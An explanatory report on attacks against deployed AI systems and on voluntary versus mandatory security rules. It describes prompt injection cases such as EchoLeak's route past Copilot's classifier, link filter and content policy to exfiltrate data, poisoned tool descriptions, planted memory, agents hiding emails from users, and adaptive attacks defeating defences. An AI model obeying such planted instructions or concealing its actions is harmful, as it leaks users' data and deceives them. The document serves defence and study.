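# Security vulnerabilities of deployed AI systems, and voluntary versus mandatory security rules

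## AI systems in use, their attackers, and the kinds of security rule

An AI system is a machine-learning model together with the software, data, tools and permissions around it. Banks use these systems to flag suspicious payments, hospitals use them to help read scans, and many companies now use them to answer customers. Attackers try to turn them against the organisations that run them, or against the people those organisations serve. Much of the work of securing them is ordinary computer security, because they run on servers and networks like any other software. The rest deals with attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, a field researchers call adversarial machine learning. Governments have responded with both advice and law.

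Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists for *AI Security Priorities*, which describes a widening gap between the adoption of AI and readiness to secure it. Several members of the team work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest they disclose, so their list of remedies deserves some caution. The conflict is less of a concern for their point that available fixes can go unused because they cost too much, there are too few staff, or they do not fit existing systems.

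### A retailer's email assistant

An online furniture shop that receives a few thousand customer emails a day might use an assistant to handle them. The assistant relies on a large language model (LLM), which has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a passage one token, or word fragment, at a time. When an email arrives, the shop's software adds it to a fixed set of instructions, called the system prompt, and sends the combined text to the model. The system prompt might require a polite answer and allow refunds of up to £50. The model may first output a request to look up an order. The software then queries the order database, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a reply, which the software sends to the customer. Software that repeatedly acts on a model's output and feeds the results back to the model is called an agent.

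An attacker can reach this system at six points. Before the shop bought the model, somebody could have planted material in the training data, much of which developers collect from the open web. The model file may come from a stranger who built hidden behaviour into it. The shop's instructions sit in the same text as the customer's message, so a customer can try to override them or coax the model into repeating them. The content the model reads is exposed to the most people, since anyone with an email account can write to the shop. The model can also use tools, here the order database and the mail server, and an attacker may obtain through the model whatever those tools permit. The model's output may be a reply, a refund request or a line on a web page, and software that acts on it unchecked can make a payment it shouldn't.

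Six cyber agencies from five countries jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and some of its examples come close to the shop's case. One is an email assistant with write access to any inbox, far more than its job requires. Another is a support agent that sorts tickets and retrieves account details. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions, and the attacker moves across to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack exploits loose permissions without having to fool the model, and a company could make the same mistake in a system without AI.

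### Why a model's flaws differ from ordinary bugs

When ordinary software has a bug, a programmer can usually find the faulty code, correct it and send out a patch. A model has no equivalent faulty code to correct. Training adjusts a huge number of numerical parameters until the outputs look right on examples, and an unwanted response comes from many of them at once. Further training may suppress the response to the inputs that testers tried but not to reworded versions of them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, contrast this with parts of cryptography where formal proofs establish security under stated conditions. Widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Engineers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

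Language models are also vulnerable because they receive instructions and data in one stream of text. A similar problem in web development is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. An attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program includes it in its own command. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's text, so the database never treats the text as a command.

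No equivalent fix exists for prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and an applicant who hides a line in the CV ordering the model to approve it for interview. The model processes both the recruiter's request and the applicant's line as text from which to predict the next token. Developers can label the CV as data, or train the model to give the recruiter's instructions priority. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C sees a good chance that the problem will never be completely fixed. Vassilev and colleagues liken the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a comparison David C calls dangerous. Both trace the problem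 to the mixing of instructions with data, but David C worries that people who hear "injection" will expect the fix for SQL injection to work here too.

Both therefore advise developers to assume that the model will sometimes produce what an attacker wants. David C repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between two developers: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. When the furniture shop's assistant handles a customer's email, ordinary code outside the model would let it query only that customer's orders. A successful injection would then expose roughly what the customer could already see on the account page. If the risk is still too high, David C writes, the task may not suit an LLM.

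It is less clear whether all this calls for separate AI security rules. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes new AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and implementation guide* (2025), the UK government justified a code specific to AI by pointing to data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and other differences from ordinary software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks, which is compatible with the UK position. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among respondents to a US government consultation that AI agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. If the respondents are right, a general cybersecurity law can cover much of the security of the shop's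 assistant even if its drafters never thought of AI.

### Attacks by goal, access, knowledge and stage

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (AI 100-2 E2025) to give the field a common vocabulary. The taxonomy separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers (such as labeling a payment fraudulent), from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It sorts attacks on each type along four dimensions.

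Attacks can be classified by the attacker's goal, among other things. An attack on availability stops others from using the system, for instance by giving a shop's AI assistant long, pointless tasks until customers get no replies. An attack on integrity makes the system do its job wrongly in the attacker's favour, for instance by approving a refund the shop does not owe. A privacy attack extracts confidential information, which Vassilev and colleagues take to include a model's own parameters as well as personal data. For generative systems they add misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions the owner placed on the output. One way to do this is a jailbreak, a user's input that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block.

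Attackers also differ in access. Some control part of the training data, the model's parameters or the source code of the learning algorithm. Others can only send queries, as any customer can. With generative systems, an attacker may be able to alter a document, web page or email that the model will take in, which the taxonomy calls resource control.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its training data and architecture, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a grey-box attacker has something in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, but white-box tests show whether a defence survives the worst case, including adaptive attacks, whose designers know the defence and work around it.

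The remaining dimension is the stage of the life cycle at which the attacker acts, training or deployment. Someone who emails the furniture shop has resource control, needs hardly any knowledge of the model and acts at the deployment stage, so almost anyone can attempt indirect prompt injection. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. To exploit one, an attacker typically needs to influence the training and then present the trigger.

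| Attack class | Stage | Access the attacker needs | Main goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Integrity, availability |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then use | Training data and a later input | Integrity |
| Model poisoning | Training or supply chain | The model's parameters | Integrity, availability |
| Evasion (adversarial examples) | Deployment | The input, or queries | Integrity |
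| Direct prompting, including jailbreaks | Deployment | Queries | Misuse, privacy, integrity |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Content the model reads | Integrity, privacy, availability |
| Data extraction and membership inference (was this record in the training data?) | Deployment | Queries | Privacy of data |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Queries | Privacy of the model |
| Energy-latency attacks (inputs that waste computing power) | Deployment | Queries | Availability |

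Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the hosting platform to older taxonomies. The table therefore omits a thief who logs in to the order database with a stolen password, although the shop's customers would lose just as much.

### Providers, deployers and what each can fix

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, matches the UK code's "developers" to providers and its "system operators" to deployers.

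An organisation can hold both roles. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, anyone responsible for creating or adapting a model or system is a developer, so the furniture shop becomes a developer if it further trains a bought model on its own emails. Under the EU definition, a shop that commissions an assistant and puts it into service under its own brand may be both provider and deployer.

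The division of labour is sharper for a shop that rents a model. The provider chooses the training data, trains the model to resist manipulation and issues updates. The shop can do none of this, and it cannot inspect the model for a planted backdoor as a programmer might inspect open-source code, because the parameters are not readable instructions. It can decide which tables the assistant may query, require an employee to approve refunds, keep logs and switch the whole system off. David C recommends logging tool calls as well as text, since attackers usually need several tries and a run of failed calls may reveal them. The law firm Ashurst describes a similar split in the UK code, which urges developers to supply security patches and operators to monitor how their systems behave.

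A provider cannot know how much one shop's order database reveals or who should see it. The deployer therefore controls some of the strongest protections, even though the underlying flaw lies elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that can look up customers' home addresses arguably already exceeds that limit.

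### Exposure

A deployer's exposure is what it still risks after its controls: the chance that an attack succeeds, multiplied by the loss the deployer bears. The EU AI Act has a broader notion of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity and does not ask who suffers it. The difference matters because, as the drafters acknowledge in the EU AI Act's *Recital 13 Deployer*, the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer. If the shop's database leaks, customers may face fraud while the shop pays for an investigation and loses some trade. Exposure can then be written as

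exposure = p × s × L

where p is the chance of a successful attack in a year, L the total loss it would cause, and s the share of that loss that falls on the deployer.

Suppose, using invented figures, that p is 2%, L is £1 million and s is 30%. The shop's exposure is then £6,000 a year, and the expected loss to everyone is £20,000. A new law requires the shop to install better controls, which halve p, and to compensate customers, which raises s to 80%. The expected loss to everyone falls to £10,000, but the shop's exposure rises to £8,000. A claim that deployers are more exposed under one regime than another is therefore hard to assess without knowing which factors have changed.

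Security researchers mostly measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a specified test. A low rate can be misleading when attackers can easily make many attempts. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that stops one email will probably stop an identical copy, though an attacker who sees the failure can rewrite the next email.

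### From advice to liability

Rules for deployers differ in what happens to an organisation that ignores them. Ignoring guidance has no direct consequence. The advice from the six cyber agencies is guidance, as is the NIST taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues state in the taxonomy that it sets no legal requirement and offers no legal defence. NIST is also preparing more practical guidelines, which are sets of security controls for particular uses such as a single agent or an LLM assistant. These are titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

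A code of practice sets out more definitely what a responsible organisation should do, often under a government's name, but compliance is voluntary. A purchasing condition removes some of that choice. If the furniture shop will buy an assistant only from a vendor that meets a named standard, the vendor must comply or lose the sale, and once it signs, the contract obliges it to comply. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once it is officially listed, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the law. Companies may comply in another way, but they must then prove it.

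A legal duty applies whether or not a customer asks for it, and a regulator can impose a penalty before any attack happens. Under liability rules, a court orders compensation after someone is harmed. The prospect of paying gives the deployer a reason to take care beforehand, even where no statute lists the controls it needs.

Security rules range from voluntary to mandatory, and a single text can move along that range. Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* reports that the British government planned to submit its voluntary code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for a global standard. By December 2025, David C was aligning his advice with the resulting ETSI specification. A buyer can write that specification into a contract, which makes it binding on the seller even without legislation.

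Other laws still apply where a security code is voluntary. The UK government reminds organisations in its code that they may have data-protection obligations wherever an AI system uses personal data. A furniture shop that ignores everything the code says about AI may still have to answer to the data-protection regulator if its order database leaks. A mandatory rule, meanwhile, may be so vague, or inspections so rare, that a company feels more pressure from its largest customer than from the state. A fair comparison of two regimes has to consider who checks compliance and what happens to companies that fail to comply, as well as whether the rule is law.

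## Prompt injection: attacks hidden in what an AI system reads

An indirect prompt injection starts with text that an attacker leaves where an AI system will later read it. For the furniture shop's assistant, this could be an ordinary customer email. Other systems read web pages, shared documents, product reviews or code comments, and an attacker can often add text to these without an account on the system itself.

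Data theft begins when the system's software retrieves the planted text, perhaps because an employee asked about a related subject, and adds it to the prompt along with the employee's question. If the attack works, the model's output includes something the attacker asked for, such as a request to search the mailbox for contracts. The software carries out the request with the employee's permissions, because it cannot tell this request from one the employee wanted. The search results go back into the prompt, and the model's next output sends them out of the organisation, for instance in an email or a request to a web server the attacker controls.

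Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists 17 published attacks of this general kind between April 2023 and June 2025, on products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Slack and others. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection".

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the emails and files that the employee has permission to open and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use this to steal data by sending the employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a paper named after the flaw, reconstructs the attack.

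Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming text for injection attempts. It would have caught a blunt command addressed to Copilot, so the researchers worded their email as a routine business request to a human reader, and the classifier let it through. The email stayed in the employee's inbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email along with internal material. The planted instructions directed the model to put the most sensitive details from its prompt into the web address of a link in its answer.

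Copilot's software removed external links from answers, but only if they were written in the usual notation. The researchers got past this filter with another notation, which keeps the address separate from the link's text. The employee still had to click the link, so the researchers replaced it with an image. A browser fetches images automatically when it displays a page, and the address it requested for this image contained the stolen details.

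Copilot's page also had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material, and the attacker's server was not on it. But the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetched previews from other addresses on request. The researchers sent the image request through this service, which passed it on to their server. Their email had also told Copilot not to mention where the instructions came from, so the employee would have noticed a broken image at most.

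Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and both companies published accounts on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no customer who had suffered an attack.

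Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection turned into actual data theft from a production system. This slightly overstates the case, since the only people known to have carried it out were researchers, and similar demonstrations came earlier. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one against the same product, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack needed a click from the victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Every control in EchoLeak worked against the obvious form of the attack, but the researchers needed only one overlooked variant at each stage and had no time pressure in looking for it.

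A similar flaw in ChatGPT, called ShadowLeak, affected Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent collect sensitive data from the inbox and visit an address containing that data. Because the request came from the agent's servers, a company that relied on monitoring its own network would have had little chance of spotting the theft, and the logs of its browsers and computers might have shown nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* dates the report of the flaw to June 2025 and the fix to early August.

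### The lethal trifecta

All these thefts require three things, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta: the agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can communicate with the outside. The theft fails if any one of them is missing. Without private data, the agent has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only what its owner wrote, the attacker's instructions never reach it. If it cannot send anything out, the data may appear in an answer on the employee's screen but does not reach the attacker.

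Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws on the list, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This is quicker than making a model immune to hidden instructions, but EchoLeak shows how easy it is to overlook a route. Any tool that can load an image, open a web page or offer a link can send data out in the web address. A vendor can block these routes in its own product, but it can't protect a customer who connects that product to three tools from other suppliers, including one that reads private files and another that posts to the web.

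The furniture shop can't remove any of the three features, because its assistant has to read strangers' emails, look up orders and reply, but it can narrow two of them. It can restrict access to private data by limiting order queries to the sender's own account, as David C's rule of thumb requires. Code outside the model could also restrict replies to the address stored on that account, so if an attacker forges a customer's address, the reply goes to the real customer.

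The trifecta is a test for data theft, but an injection can do damage without stealing any data. Someone with a genuine account could use a well-written injection to collect a £50 refund that the shop does not owe, and none of the restrictions above would stop them.

### Poisoned tool descriptions and planted memory

Agents read tool descriptions as well as messages and documents. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to a model. Each tool's supplier writes a description of it, and the software puts this description in the prompt so that the model can select the right tool and fill in its inputs. An attacker who supplies one tool can therefore put instructions in its description that affect how the agent uses all the others.

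SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration of prompt injection by the security company Invariant Labs in April 2025. The user's agent had a legitimate WhatsApp tool and another tool that supplied a random fact each day. The fact tool was harmless at first, but its description later changed to include instructions about WhatsApp, and the agent then used the WhatsApp tool to send the user's message history to the attacker's phone number. Unlike a malicious plug-in, the attack required no harmful code. Software could guard against the delayed change by storing the description when the tool is approved and stopping if it changes, but this would not protect against a description that was malicious from the start.

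An injection can last longer if the assistant has memory. Some assistants save notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or the state of a project, and the software adds these notes to later prompts. If an injection gets the assistant to save a false note, the attack continues even after the company deletes the email that started it. The model may also treat the note as more reliable than the email, because the note comes from the assistant's own records.

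Attacks of this kind continued in 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included the browser agent Claude for Chrome and an agent's memory. SmarterArticles describes attackers planting configuration files that agents load and trust in every session, which has much the same effect as planting a false memory.

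### What two public competitions found

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. In March and April 2025 the company Gray Swan AI ran a public red-teaming competition sponsored by the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times in 44 simulated deployments, one of which gave an assistant access to patients' medical records. Participants made the agents violate their rules more than 62,000 times, and they succeeded against every model on every behaviour the organisers had targeted.

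Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests in the chat. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, such as changing file permissions, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%. The overall rate calculated from the raw totals is much lower, about 3.4%, probably because the published averages count user sessions, which can contain several attempts. The difference between direct and indirect attacks is more informative than either rate alone. Developers had trained these models for years to refuse bad requests from users, but had apparently done less about bad requests contained in material the models read, such as log files.

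*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition devoted to indirect injection. In nearly every scenario, the attack also had to stay hidden from the user, which made the test more realistic. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

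The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace for every model, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas when the competition ended.

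These attackers could see the conversation before the injection point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger emailing a shop would lack both advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Some of the team work for companies whose models were tested, although participants saw the models only under random names. The later competition counted every attempt and required concealment, both of which lower the rate, so the fall from 27.1% to single figures does not measure a year's progress.

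To test whether attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. The 2025 competition showed the same asymmetry. A sensible strategy for attackers is therefore to develop the text against the most resistant model available and then use it everywhere.

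Some attacks hardly needed adapting. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant submitted every version of it. General ability was a poor guide to which models would resist attacks, so choosing a highly capable model does not ensure security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

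### Repeated attempts

A 1% success rate gives an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but only if the attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which a single strong injection got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. If attempts were independent, that rate would produce at least one success in 38% of cases after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, showing that the attempts were not independent.

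| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The most likely reason is that some targets are much harder to attack than others. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that the attack always works on one company in a hundred and never works on the other 99. Sending 100 emails to a randomly chosen company would then work 1% of the time, the same as sending one.

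Attackers who rewrite their failed attempts push the figure in the opposite direction. The risks to different companies are also not independent. If thousands of shops rent the same model, a text that works on one assistant will probably work on many others, so the shops will tend to suffer losses at the same time. An insurer that treated those shops as separate risks would badly underestimate its losses in its worst year.

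### Defences against an attacker who knows them

A defence can block every attack on a fixed list and still be useless against someone who knows how it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods chosen to suit each one. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks and the rest against injections, and most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

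One of their automated methods works by a kind of breeding. It proposes several attack texts, scores how close each one came to the goal, keeps the best and has a language model write variations on them. Another trains the attacking model itself, rewarding it for texts that work. The team also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. For the main injection defences, the automated search produced these results:

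| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off part of the prompt with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
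| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a benchmark's fixed list, and the reported figure for MetaSecAlign was 2%. On a subset of the scenarios, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

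The conditions favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and their search received the detectors' confidence scores after each try, which someone emailing a furniture shop would not get. The tests also used different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% does not establish that it is the best of the group. The experiment does refute the original claim of near-total protection. It also casts doubt on the popular advice to wrap external text in tags and tell the model not to obey anything inside them. Reddy and Gujral suggest that this could have blocked EchoLeak, and it might have stopped that particular email, but Spotlighting relies on much the same idea and failed against almost every adaptive attack.

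### Training and filters since October 2025

Only the provider can train a model to resist injections, so the shop's part in this defence is to choose a good model and move to better ones as they appear. The shop has to cover the price of the model and retest its assistant after each change. A newer model can be much more resistant. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks they had collected, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

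Anthropic's models have improved further since then. In a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's own test of browser agents, Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 scenarios. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 reported that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test included, but warned that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

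Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a remarkable result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with it at the usual 95% level (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). Real attackers don't choose attacks at random. Anthropic's finding also concerns its own software, so a company that builds its own browser agent around the same model can't assume the same figure. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved, and that a researcher at OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, called it an "unresolved problem" the following June. Falling success rates don't contradict either statement, because nobody has shown that the remaining attacks are impossible to find.

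The setting can affect vulnerability to prompt injection as much as the model does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical screen with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A deployer who relied only on the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of using the model to operate a screen.

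*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times, so a model trained on it learns to resist that attack and little else.

Filters are easier for a deployer to add because they sit outside the model and need no retraining, but their results vary widely. Anthropic tested its browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, and measured success as a share of the attacks each model encountered. For Opus 4.5, the success rate was 8.0% with the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set, a reduction of more than four-fifths. Safeguards helped proportionally less on the screen-operating version of Opus 4.6, where they cut the rate from 78.6% to 57.1%.

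A major drawback of filters is that they also block genuine messages. Many of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues collected look like dull company procedure, such as a policy that every rescheduled meeting requires the deletion of a temporary file. A filter strict enough to catch these will also stop real procedures. If the shop receives 3,000 emails a day and its filter wrongly flags 1% of them, an employee has 30 extra emails to read. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Willison is more sceptical and points out that products advertising a 95% catch rate would fail by the standards of web security, where an attacker can keep trying.

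### Approval, permissions and separation

Human approval means that an employee must approve an action the model requests before it is carried out. It is an obvious choice for refunds, and the time it takes is easy to estimate. If 150 of the shop's daily emails lead to a proposed refund and each takes a minute to check, the checks take two and a half hours a day. The benefit is much less certain, because neither the two competitions nor Nasr and colleagues measured how many injected actions a person would catch at an approval prompt.

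There are two reasons to doubt that the number is high. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user had already approved the tool that sent the messages, so there was no new tool to approve. Dziemian and colleagues also consider the full logs of an agent's actions too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Approval should work better when the employee sees a specific action and can check it against information the attacker did not write. For example, an employee asked to approve "Refund £50 on this order, which the courier records as delivered undamaged" has grounds to refuse, which a summary the model wrote after reading the attacker's email would not provide.

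Limited permissions don't change the attack success rate, but they reduce the loss when an attack succeeds. In the formula for exposure, they mainly lower L. They can also make the system less useful. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft's changes after EchoLeak reportedly included an option to exclude external communications from some of Copilot's answers. An employee who uses it may get an answer that ignores a supplier's latest email. Permissions also can't block an action that the job requires. An assistant that sorts email must be able to mark messages as read, and the attacker needed only that ability in the contract-deadline scenario.

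Designs that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data go further. They assume that a model that has read an attacker's text may produce anything, and they prevent its output from triggering a consequential action. Willison recommends two papers on how to do this. One describes six design patterns, and the other presents CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. Dziemian and colleagues also call for such designs, because the transfer results suggest that training one model at a time will not be enough.

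The shop could apply the principle by splitting its assistant. One model reads the customer's email but has no tools. It fills in a short form with an order number and a choice from a fixed list, such as "where is my order" or "item damaged". Ordinary code rejects anything that does not fit the form, then looks up the order and selects the next step. Instructions in the email never reach a component that can search the database or send mail, however persuasive they are. Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among their 12 defences, so their results give no reason to think that this kind of separation fails as delimiters and detectors do.

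This separation makes the system less flexible. If a customer writes that the sofa is fine but the instructions have been destroyed, the request doesn't fit any item on the list, and an employee has to answer. Willison also notes that these designs don't help people who combine ready-made tools themselves, since somebody has to build the separation into the software. Separation also doesn't prevent false claims. A customer can still choose "item damaged" for a sofa that arrived in perfect condition, so the shop needs to check the claim just as it would if an employee had read the email.

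## Attacks through ordinary queries: forced errors, extracted data and copied models

Some attacks are more technical than lying to a furniture shop's AI assistant about a damaged sofa, but they need no more access than the lying customer has. The attacker sends inputs like any other user, reads the outputs, and works out from them how to force an error, get past a refusal, recover part of the training data or build a copy of the model.

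### Adversarial examples

Suppose the shop adds a model that scores the photos customers attach to damage claims. The shop's software pays the refund if the score is below zero, which means the furniture looks damaged, and sends the claim to an employee if the score is above zero, which means it looks intact. A dishonest customer with an intact sofa wants a photo that looks normal to a person but scores below zero. Such a photo is an adversarial example, an input altered, often only slightly, so that a model misjudges it.

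Researchers usually write the attacker's problem as

maximise J(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where x is the original photo as a list of numbers, y is its correct label and δ is the change. J is the model's loss, which here means the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The limit ε caps how far any single number may move.

The simplest model to attack is a linear one, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

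f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so n is about 3,000. In this example, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and ε is 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps out of 255. The attacker subtracts 0.03 from every number with a positive weight and adds 0.03 to every number with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.0003 on average, so 3,000 changes lower it by 0.9. A photo that scored +0.5 now scores −0.4, so the shop pays.

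Random noise of the same size would barely change the model's output, because the effects of the pixel changes would mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01, the typical shift would be 0.03 × 0.01 × √3,000, or about 0.016. A model can therefore classify thousands of grainy phone photos correctly and still fail against an attacker, because ordinary testing almost never includes an image in which every pixel change shifts the output in the same direction.

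Most image models in use are deep networks, whose scores behave almost like simple weighted sums when the input changes very slightly. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate how the loss responds to each pixel, change the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and repeat, trimming any change that exceeds ε. An ordinary user, who does not have the parameters, can send many slightly different photos and watch how the output changes, or develop the altered photo against a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target model.

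### Accuracy lost to adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates altered inputs during training and teaches the model to answer them correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image models trained this way with ordinary models, using results from a public leaderboard. The leaderboard's standard test combines four attacks, and robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still labels correctly under them. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets consist of tiny images in 10 and 100 categories, while ImageNet has larger photos in 1,000 categories.

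| Benchmark and ε | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

No model on the leaderboard is newer than 2024, so these figures may understate what a developer could achieve now. Even so, after a decade of research on this narrow version of the problem, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 3% can still fool the best CIFAR-10 entry on a quarter of the images.

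Perfect robustness is probably the wrong target, because altering images as small as those in the CIFAR-10 dataset sometimes obscures the object for people too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a 2024 paper, put human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at about 90%, roughly 15 percentage points above the best model of the time. The estimate comes from a small test and assumes that people would correctly label every image that model got right.

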